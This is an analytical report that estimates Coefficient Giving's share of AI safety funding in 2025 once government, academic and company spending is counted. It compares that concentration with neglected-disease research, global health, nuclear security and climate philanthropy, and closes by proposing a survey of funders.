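Dollar figures for 2025 use a rate of $1.34 to the pound. The rate comes from OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project, which MLex's *OpenAI gives $7.5m to UK's global Alignment Project for AI safety* (2026) reports as $7.5 million and the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports as £5.6 million.

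The AI Security Institute tests leading AI models and advises the British government on their risks. Its budget of £66 million ($88 million) was more than Longview Philanthropy directed to AI safety in 2025. The figure comes from the budget plans of its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025), which also set aside £60 million for each of the following four years. The institute had just over 100 technical staff by March 2026 (DSIT, 2026), so its budget came to at most $880,000 per technical employee, which also covers policy staff and computing. That is close to the $1 million per person assumed in the middle estimate for AI companies, although companies pay higher salaries.

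DSIT warns that its spending plans may not match the final accounts. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research for the British government, spent 17% less than its authorised limit. Its *Annual Report + Accounts 2025–26* (2026) gives spending of £152.3 million against a limit of £183.9 million. If the AI Security Institute underspent by the same proportion, it would spend $73 million of its $88 million budget.

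Most of ARIA's money is unrelated to AI safety. The relevant programme is Safeguarded AI, which has £59 million. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* dates the programme from mid-2024 to the end of 2027, so an even spread would be £16.9 million a year. Spending must have been lower in the first months, because an even spread would give the programme more than three-quarters of the £16.5 million that ARIA spent on all its research in 2024–25. An even spread seems reasonable for 2025–26, because a second method gives a similar figure. The £59 million equals 11.5% of ARIA's active research agreements, and 11.5% of that year's research spending is £14.7 million. The two estimates put the programme's 2025–26 spending at roughly $20–23 million.

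Two changes to the programme affect how to count it. ARIA cancelled an £18 million award for machine learning research and moved the money to software tools, so a database built from old announcements may include a grant that nobody received. Ammann explains that ARIA has also shifted its aim from building international agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind mathematically verified "gatekeepers" to making society more resilient. The current call in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* pays teams to use AI to write secure software with machine-checked proofs, and some of that work is ordinary cybersecurity. Counting only half of the programme would raise Coefficient Giving's share by about one percentage point.

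Announcements of government packages need the same sorting. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists £415 million under AI security, including £120 million in new money for the AI Security Institute. Most of the rest, £165 million for biosecurity and £130 million for cyber defence, falls outside the definition used here. Computer Weekly reported in 2026 that the government is disbanding DSIT and moving its work to a new department, which may make the institute's accounts harder to follow.

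AI Forge is a joint programme of the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It works with CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models and develops standards for them. Manifund lists the programme's subjects as interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control, robustness and assurance. Ten awards would add $15 million to the 2026 total and lower Coefficient Giving's expected share that year by less than half a percentage point.

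The totals below leave out CAISI's own budget and public programmes in Canada, the EU and Asia, so they overstate Coefficient Giving's share somewhat. Another $10 million of open grants would lower that share by about one percentage point. EU grants are easy to count twice, because member and associated countries pay for them. Britain, for example, planned to contribute £2.7 billion to EU programmes in 2025/26. A safety grant from one of those programmes should count once, under either the EU or the countries that fund it.

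### Why running costs need their own row

A nonprofit that loses its main donor can't apply for the AI Security Institute's running budget instead, just as it can't apply for companies' internal spending. Mixing such budgets with open grants can also badly distort the figures for a small field. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became the institute. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* mentions the taskforce but leaves it out of its summary of other funding. Counting the whole amount in 2023, at about $128 million, would have cut Open Philanthropy's share from 57% to 22%, even though few organisations would have had any more money to apply for.

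Published accounts don't always make clear whether a government body's grants are part of its budget. The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year and can "mobilize" more than £15 million in grants, but it is unclear whether its own contribution to those grants comes out of the £66 million. The same doubt applies to its Challenge Fund, which the UK government describes as a £5 million programme for research on AI security. An estimator should either subtract these grants from the budget or show the total with and without that subtraction.

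### Removing private money from public totals

Public programmes can contain donations, so the tracing procedure described earlier applies to them too. The NSF programme is the simplest example because we know Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of the $20 million, which leaves $15 million from the government. The next table assumes both parts were spread evenly over 2023 and 2024, and adds the 2023 half to the three-funder total for that year.

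| Treatment of the NSF programme in 2023 | Open Philanthropy, $ million | Total, $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 46.0 | 80.3 | 57% |
| Treat all $10 million as public | 46.0 | 90.3 | 51% |
| Credit Open Philanthropy with $2.5 million more | 48.5 | 90.3 | 54% |
| Add only the public $7.5 million | 46.0 | 87.8 | 52% |

The third row is correct if Open Philanthropy's $46 million excludes its gift to the programme, and the fourth is correct if the $46 million includes it. The second row is wrong in both cases. McAleese made a related mistake. He meant to count only academic research that funders linked to effective altruism hadn't paid for, but his total of $11 million for 2023 includes the full $10 million from the NSF programme. Without Open Philanthropy's part, the total would be $8.5 million.

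The Alignment Project is harder to account for because it has sixteen backers and only one of their contributions has been published. The AI Security Institute lists five public bodies among the backers: itself, ARIA, the British research funder UKRI, and the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes. Four others are companies, and most of the rest are philanthropies or investors. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the project began with over £15 million and gained new backers and another £12 million in February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

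Subtracting OpenAI's gift from the £27 million leaves at most £21.4 million ($29 million) of public money, and the true figure is lower because other companies and philanthropies also gave. DIGIT reported at the launch that support would include up to £5 million of cloud computing credits, as well as venture capital from private investors. If the credits are part of the £27 million and came from Amazon's cloud business, the public part is at most £16.4 million. There is no useful lower limit, but a researcher could find the public total by asking the institute for separate subtotals for governments, companies and philanthropies, which wouldn't reveal what any single donor gave.

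The year of the grants is also uncertain. The government announced the first 60 grants in February 2026, but the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* refers to grants awarded in 2025. It lists the first round at over £27 million, so the round appears to have used the whole pool. In February, the government promised a second round that summer, but the project's website now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, so adding an assumed second round to the 2026 total would be a mistake.

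Some of this money may already be in Trace, a database of private grants. Manifund lists the AI Security Institute and Schmidt Sciences, a backer of the Alignment Project, among Trace's sources. Anyone who adds a government row to a total from Trace should first remove the institute's grants from that total, then check whether Schmidt Sciences' contribution appears under its own name.

### Three ways to estimate university spending

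Universities also pay for safety research from general research grants, teaching income and government scholarships. None of this money appears in the programmes above. There are three main ways to estimate it.

**Counting grants by keyword** in public research funders' databases produces a list that others can check, but the result depends on the search terms. The NSF programme's description, as McAleese quotes it, mentions "unknown unknowns" and reverse-engineering models, so a search for "alignment" would miss it. A search for "safe" can catch too much. In 2022 UKRI announced £117 million for doctoral training in AI, with "responsible and trustworthy AI" as one of seven priority areas, alongside health, agriculture and the creative industries. A seventh of the money, spread over four-year doctorates, would be about £4.2 million a year, and much of that would go to topics other than severe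 harm.

**Counting researchers** works like the headcount method for companies, with one extra step to remove people whom philanthropists already pay for:

academic spending = *N* × *a* × *c* × (1 − *p*),

where *N* is the number of safety researchers found, *a* the fraction who work at universities, *c* the yearly cost of each and *p* the fraction of that cost paid by philanthropy.

McAleese found more than 200 people who listed "AI Safety" on their Google Scholar profiles, many of them at companies or nonprofits. If half are at universities, each costs $100,000 a year, and philanthropy pays for 80% of their work, other sources spend $2 million a year. If each instead costs $300,000 and philanthropy pays for half, other sources spend $15 million. Doctoral students cost less than $100,000 a year. The UKRI programme costs at most £58,500 per student per year, and the NSF's graduate fellowships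 cost about $49,000. Many students who work on safety probably have no such profile, so the count misses them.

**Discounting related fields** means multiplying the money spent on subjects such as robustness and interpretability by how relevant the work is to severe risks. The NSF spends about $1 billion a year on computer science. If 5% of that went to related subjects, the discounted total would be $1 million at 2% relevance and $25 million at 50%. McAleese cites an estimate of this kind, in which academia contributes about as much to AI safety as effective altruism does.

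Discounting academic funding by its relevance to safety measures how useful the work is to the field rather than how much anyone spends on safety. The definition used here covers money meant to prevent severe harm, and most of these academics have other aims. The argument for discounting is that academia is so large that even a small fraction of its work could matter. For example, a method for finding hidden flaws in a medical model may later help somebody test a dangerous one. But there is no natural way to set the relevance figure, and the estimate rises in direct proportion to it.

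McAleese's own model for 2023 gave a range of $220,000 to $64 million. The low figure includes only academics connected to effective altruism, and the high one adds contributions from everyone else. That choice explains most of the range, since salaries and overheads might vary by a factor of three or four, while the high figure is 290 times the low one. McAleese settled on about $1 million a year, which he called conservative, because he thought philanthropists already paid for most of the academic groups he named. Adding $220,000 to the 2023 total barely changes Open Philanthropy's share, while adding $64 million lowers it from 57% to 32%.

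The acknowledgements in published papers could narrow this range. A researcher could take a random sample of recent safety papers, keep those with university authors and record the funders named in each. Papers seldom list how much each funder gave, so the simplest rule is to divide credit for each paper equally among its funders. This would give a rough estimate of *p*, the least certain number in the headcount formula. The estimate would miss university salaries, which authors rarely acknowledge.

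The academic estimate must also leave out public grants that are already in the total. For example, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announces two projects under Safeguarded AI. Their funding is part of ARIA's £59 million, so it shouldn't be counted again as Oxford's. Across all its programmes, ARIA awarded 38% of its 2025–26 research funding to universities. If the same proportion holds for Safeguarded AI, a full count of academic work would include about $9 million of the programme's yearly spending.

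### The 2025 share under wider totals

Each row in the next table includes everything in the rows above it.

| Money included | Total, $ million | Coefficient Giving's share | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy alone | 573 | 71% | How much donated money comes through one funder? |
| Open government grants | 603–631 | 65–68% | How much of the money that outsiders can apply for comes through it? |
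| Government running costs | 684–720 | 57–60% | How much spending by donors and safety programmes comes through it? |
| Academic work | 685–784 | 52–60% | How much safety work outside companies does it pay for? |
| Companies' internal spending | 733–1,550 | 26–56% | How much of all safety work does it pay for? |

The open grants consist of $23 million from ARIA, $7 million from the Challenge Fund, and $0–29 million of public money from the Alignment Project. ARIA's programme is spread over its term, an exception to the rule of counting commitments, because ARIA signed its agreements at different times. If ARIA had committed the whole £59 million in 2025, the share in the second row would be 60–62%.

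The low total for government running costs assumes that the AI Security Institute pays for its grants out of its £66 million, and the high total assumes that the grants are extra. The academic row uses McAleese's 2023 range without adjusting for growth, because the range is so wide that an adjustment would add little. The upper end of the range probably counts some of ARIA's money twice, but correcting this would raise the share by less than one percentage point. The last row uses the low and high company estimates.

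Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the total until company spending is included. Other governments would need to have spent another $99–134 million on safety in 2025, more than the AI Security Institute's whole budget, to bring Coefficient Giving's share in the third row down to half. Counting the British government as a single funder raises the effective number of funders from 1.9 to between 2.5 and 2.7.

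The main series already includes companies' grants to outsiders, so for consistency it should also include open government grants. The philanthropy-only figure is still worth publishing alongside it, because many groups can't use public money. Computer Weekly reported that applicants for Britain's £8.5 million in safety grants had to be based there. The NSF programme accepted only American institutions, and AI Forge is open only to American universities. A policy group in Brussels couldn't apply to any of the three, so for its purposes the share is closer to 71%.

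## Comparing AI safety with other fields that depend on donors

Whether a top-donor share of 71% is high for AI safety depends partly on what is normal in other fields that depend on donations. The Gates Foundation provided 83% of philanthropic funding for research on neglected diseases in 2023, and 55% of philanthropic funding for health in developing countries over four years. In nuclear security, the largest donor's share was between a third and a half. These figures come from different kinds of records, so comparing them with the AI safety figure requires some care.

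### Making the comparison fair

"Largest funder" has to mean the same thing in every field. AI safety's 71% counts all the money Coefficient Giving directed, including money from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna. The Gates Foundation's figures likewise include money from Warren Buffett, who pledged the bulk of his giving to the foundation in 2006. The 71% is therefore the right figure to compare with the Gates Foundation's, rather than the lower share for Moskovitz and Tuna alone.

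Measures of how concentrated a field's funding is depend most on whether they count government money. According to the OECD's *Trends in private philanthropy for sustainable development*, the Gates Foundation gave 28% of the $68.2 billion in philanthropy for development from 2020 to 2023. Governments gave $769.8 billion in official aid over the same years, and including it cuts the foundation's share to about 2%. But public money belongs in the total only if it pays for similar work. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma 2022) compares donors' giving with $63.4 billion a year of US government spending, much of which pays for the nuclear weapons that donors are concerned about.

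Most of the surveys below record money paid out, while the AI safety series records commitments. In the earlier example of two-year grants, counting payments instead of commitments lowered Coefficient Giving's 2025 share from 68% to 61%. AI safety may therefore look somewhat more concentrated here than it would in a survey of payments.

A small, young field may have one large donor simply because others haven't arrived yet, so age and size matter when comparing fields. Age is hard to match because the main survey of neglected-disease research covers only 2007 onward, and the MacArthur Foundation had funded nuclear work for about 40 years before it left. Fields are easier to match by size. Philanthropic funding for neglected-disease research ($929 million in 2023) is closest to AI safety's $573 million in 2025, and nuclear security's $47 million a year is close to the $40 million AI safety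 received in 2019.

### Research on neglected diseases

Diseases such as malaria, tuberculosis and sleeping sickness mostly affect poor countries, so drug companies have little commercial reason to work on them. The yearly G-FINDER survey tracks who funds research on these diseases. Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025) reports its results for 2023.

| Source of money, 2023 | $ million | Share of all money | Share of philanthropy |
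|---|---|---|---|
| US government | 1,968 | 47% | – |
| Other governments and international bodies | 654 | 16% | – |
| Gates Foundation | 775 | 19% | 83% |
| Other philanthropy | 154 | 4% | 17% |
| Companies | 619 | 15% | – |
| Total | 4,170 | 100% | 100% |

The second-largest philanthropic funder, Wellcome, gave about $109 million, calculated from how much its funding fell that year. The effective number of philanthropic funders was 1.4, compared with 1.9 for AI safety.

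Reliance on a few sources has long been a concern in this field. The survey's tenth edition prompted a Devex article titled *R&D for neglected diseases reliant on just two donors*. In 2023 the two largest sources, the US government and the Gates Foundation, supplied 66% of the funding.

The Gates Foundation helps show how concentrated funding is by paying for G-FINDER, which measures the foundation's own share. The survey team compares funders' reports with recipients' reports, which makes the amounts hard to distort, so bias is more likely to come from the choice of what to count. G-FINDER covers the development of new products and leaves out advocacy, training and research on health systems. A different scope could change the largest funder's share.

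### Health in developing countries

The 55% for health comes from the OECD's *Conclusions and way forward* and covers 2020 to 2023. Health received 40% of all development philanthropy, or about $6.8 billion a year. *Conclusions and way forward* gives the 55% without the other health funders' shares, but the bounds given earlier for a funder with more than half of the money put the effective number of funders between 2.0 and 3.3.

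The OECD has surveyed foundations three times, and the Gates Foundation's share of giving to all development causes fell each time. The first two rows of the table come from Alliance magazine and DevelopmentAid's *Private philanthropy in international development, between praise and criticism*.

| Period | Foundations surveyed | Gates Foundation's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2015 | 143 | 49% |
| 2016–2019 | 205 | 38% |
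| 2020–2023 | 506 | 28% |

The Gates Foundation's share of the field's funding fell from 38% in 2016–2019 to 28% in 2020–2023, but much of that fall comes from a change in the survey. The foundation gave about $19 billion in each period, while the total rose by about $18 billion in constant prices. The OECD attributes most of that increase to the survey's larger sample, which now covers many more foundations in China, India and Mexico. Some of the fall in share is real, because smaller foundations that answered both surveys gave more.

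AI safety funding could also appear to become less concentrated just because Trace adds funders to its records. The 55% figure for health would probably also be higher if the OECD had kept its original sample.

### Nuclear security after MacArthur

Between 2014 and 2020, the MacArthur Foundation gave an average of about $15 million a year to nuclear work, or 32% of the roughly $47 million a year the field received from private philanthropy. Toma took both figures from an association of peace and security funders. She had worked there and was arguing for more donations, so she was not neutral.

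MacArthur put its own share at about 45%, counting only money for civil society groups, mainly in the United States. If its giving under that definition was also $15 million, those groups received about $33 million in total.

In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation decided to end its nuclear programme. Its *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World* explains that a review had concluded the programme would not meet its goals in the time set for it. The foundation committed a final $30 million for 2021 to 2023, an average of $10 million a year, and Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down* lists the programme as closed in 2023. MacArthur had funded research centres, university programmes and grassroots campaigns, according to the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*.

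In 2022, Toma forecast that the field's total would fall only to $42 million, because Longview Philanthropy planned to give about $10 million a year. Without Longview, it would have fallen to $32 million. Readers can check the forecast against the association's totals for 2024 onwards.

If the forecast was right, the field's concentration may have changed very little. The Carnegie Corporation, another of the largest funders, gave no more than MacArthur, so the largest funder's new share would be between 24% (if that was Longview, with $10 million) and 36% (if it was Carnegie, with $15 million). A field can lose its largest donor and a tenth of its money and still appear less concentrated on every index used here.

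### Climate and farm animals

Climate philanthropy has good estimates of total giving, but they don't include the largest donor's share. ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2024* (2024) estimates that foundations and individuals gave $9.3–15.8 billion to limit climate change in 2023, about the same range that Coefficient Giving used for its comparison with AI safety. ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) estimates $11.7–18.4 billion for 2024.

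Even so, the totals make it very unlikely that one donor gives as large a share of climate funding as in AI safety. A donor would have needed to give $8.3–13.1 billion in 2024 to supply 71% of the money. Preliminary OECD data in Devex's *Money Matters* show that the Gates Foundation gave $5.5 billion to all development causes in 2023. Foundations apparently gave $6 billion of the 2024 climate total, according to ClimateWorks' *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020*. Even if a single foundation had given all of that, its share would have been only 33–51%.

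ClimateWorks has an interest in these estimates because it wants climate giving to grow. Its funders include the Bezos Earth Fund, the Children's Investment Fund Foundation and Open Philanthropy (Beasley, 2023, *Climate philanthropy report shows disappointing lack of funding*).

Jack Lewars, who wants more large grantmakers, writes that Coefficient Giving is widely thought to be the largest funder of farm animal welfare worldwide. That is a ranking, and calculating Coefficient Giving's share of the field's funding would require a total compiled by someone else.

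Berger told Semafor that Coefficient Giving funds farm animal work partly because the topic is neglected. A funder that looks for causes with little other money will tend to dominate the ones it picks, so Coefficient Giving's large share of AI safety funding may partly reflect how it chooses causes.

### The fields side by side

The table uses three measures: the top share, the effective number of funders, and the ratio of the largest funder's giving to the second-largest's. Each government counts as one funder. The rows with public money leave out companies and include the running costs of government programmes.

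| Field and money counted | Year | $ million a year | Largest funder | Top share | Effective number | Largest ÷ second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, philanthropy | 2025 | 573 | Coefficient Giving | 71% | 1.9 | 6.8 |
| Neglected-disease research, philanthropy | 2023 | 929 | Gates Foundation | 83% | 1.4 | 7.1 |
| Health in developing countries, philanthropy | 2020–2023 | 6,800 | Gates Foundation | 55% | 2.0–3.3 | – |
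| Nuclear security, philanthropy | 2014–2020 | 47 | MacArthur | 32–45% | 2.4–9.8 | – |
| Climate mitigation, philanthropy | 2024 | 11,700–18,400 | – | – | – | – |
| Farm animal welfare, philanthropy | – | – | Probably Coefficient Giving | – | – | – |
| AI safety with public money | 2025 | 684–720 | Coefficient Giving | 57–60% | 2.5–2.7 | 2.8–3.7 |
| Neglected-disease research with public money | 2023 | 3,551 | US government | 55% | 2.8 | 2.5 |

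AI safety funding is highly concentrated, but not uniquely so. Its philanthropic funding is less concentrated than that of neglected-disease research, and the two fields are almost equally concentrated once public money is included. The main difference is that the largest funder of neglected-disease research is a government, while the largest funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, a private grantmaker. Even with public money included, Coefficient Giving provides more than half of AI safety funding, whereas the Gates Foundation provides only 22% of funding for neglected-disease research.

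Small size alone doesn't explain why AI safety funding is concentrated. In 2019, when the field was about as large as nuclear security, Open Philanthropy supplied 70–88% of its money, roughly twice MacArthur's share of nuclear security funding. Age may explain more, since nuclear security had decades to attract donors.

These fields are a poor sample for judging how concentrated funding usually is. Nuclear security and global health attract attention partly because each had a famous large donor, so funding for a random selection of causes might look less concentrated.

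The comparison also can't show whether a given level of concentration does harm. MacArthur's share was about half of Coefficient Giving's, yet Toma expected MacArthur's exit to cause a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". Many of the organisations MacArthur supported had few other major funders, which the top funder's share doesn't measure.

Concentration can also rise because a large donor gives more. The Gates Foundation's share of neglected-disease philanthropy rose from 81% to 83% in 2023 because it increased its giving by $125 million. Governments and companies cut back that year, and the field's total funding fell by $29 million. It would have fallen by $154 million if the foundation had kept its giving level.

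*Funders Float 'Natural Selection' For Non-Profit Neglected Disease Drug Developers* (Anderson, 2026) reports that in 2024 the Gates Foundation cut by nearly a quarter its grants to product development partnerships, which are nonprofits that develop medicines companies won't. This put them at risk because the foundation supplied almost half of their money. The cut was worth roughly $35 million, and Britain gave them about $22 million more that year. One of the best known, the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, reduced its research spending by 23% in 2025. Judging the harm would require knowing which projects stopped, why, and whether they were worth continuing.

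### What AI safety's records lack

AI safety's databases mostly compile what funders choose to publish, whereas G-FINDER surveys funders, intermediaries and developers each year. Respondents report every relevant grant they paid or received, with the purpose, the amount and the other party's name. *G-FINDER*, a description of the method that Policy Cures Research published under its earlier name, explains that staff match the two sides' reports and contact both parties when the reports differ. The same check would expose large grants missing from Coefficient Giving's database.

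A written scope also settles most borderline cases. An advisory committee helps define which diseases, products and types of research count, and staff check every grant against those rules. Grants that can't be assigned to one disease go into separate categories, so nobody has to guess what share belongs to each disease. AI safety has no agreed scope, which is why there are three versions of Coefficient Giving's total for 2025.

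According to Policy Cures Research's *Funding flows*, G-FINDER's standard view includes what funders give to intermediaries but excludes what those intermediaries then grant. An alternative view does the reverse, to show who finally receives the money.

The standard view gives the right answer without a matrix calculation in the earlier example with donors P and Q and two funds. P paid out $64 million and Q $31 million, so P's share is 67%, which matches the result from tracing. This works because both funds spent all their income that year. It would fail where the recipient holds a gift for years, as with Vitalik Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute.

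G-FINDER also reports how much of a change in funding comes from a change in who answered its survey. Small drug companies' reported spending rose by 22% in 2023, but it fell by nearly half among firms that answered in both 2022 and 2023. Yearly figures for AI safety funding need the same correction.

### What a survey of AI safety funders would need

A survey of AI safety funders could start with a small group. CGAP, which promotes financial services for poor people, alternates between a full survey of funders and a short one. According to CGAP's *Funder Survey 2020 Methodology*, the 18 funders in the short version accounted for 90% of the full group's commitments, and staff scaled up their figures to estimate the rest. In AI safety, four organisations moved 94% of the money in Manifund's 2025 list. The thirteen funders with forecasts for 2026 would therefore be enough for a short survey,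 and a longer one every second year could find new donors.

The questionnaire should ask for:

- each grant's recipient, purpose and term, with both the amount committed and the amount paid each year
- the original donor, or a statement that the donor is not one of the largest funders under another name
- a fund's income by source and its balance at the start and end of the year
- separate amounts for cash, investments and donated computing.

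Recipients should report their income as well. That would reveal missing grants and show, without a second survey, how much each organisation depends on its largest donor.

Confidentiality is probably the hardest part of such a survey. OECD's *Methodology* describes non-disclosure agreements under which only combined figures become public. AI companies could report staff numbers, salaries and direct project costs, as drug companies do to G-FINDER, which would narrow the $48–766 million range for their 2025 safety spending. However, if only two companies took part, each could work out the other's spending from the combined figure, so the survey should publish a combined figure only when at least three companies take part and none accounts for nearly all of it.

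The survey would also need funding. If Coefficient Giving were the only funder, it would have the same conflict of interest that the Gates Foundation has with G-FINDER. Several funders could share the cost, or a university could run the survey with public money.

A survey would still be slow. G-FINDER's results for 2023 came out on 30 January 2025, and on that schedule AI safety's figures for 2026 would arrive in early 2028. Because people in the field expect it to triple in a year, the largest funders' totals should come out first, within a few months, and the checked grants later.
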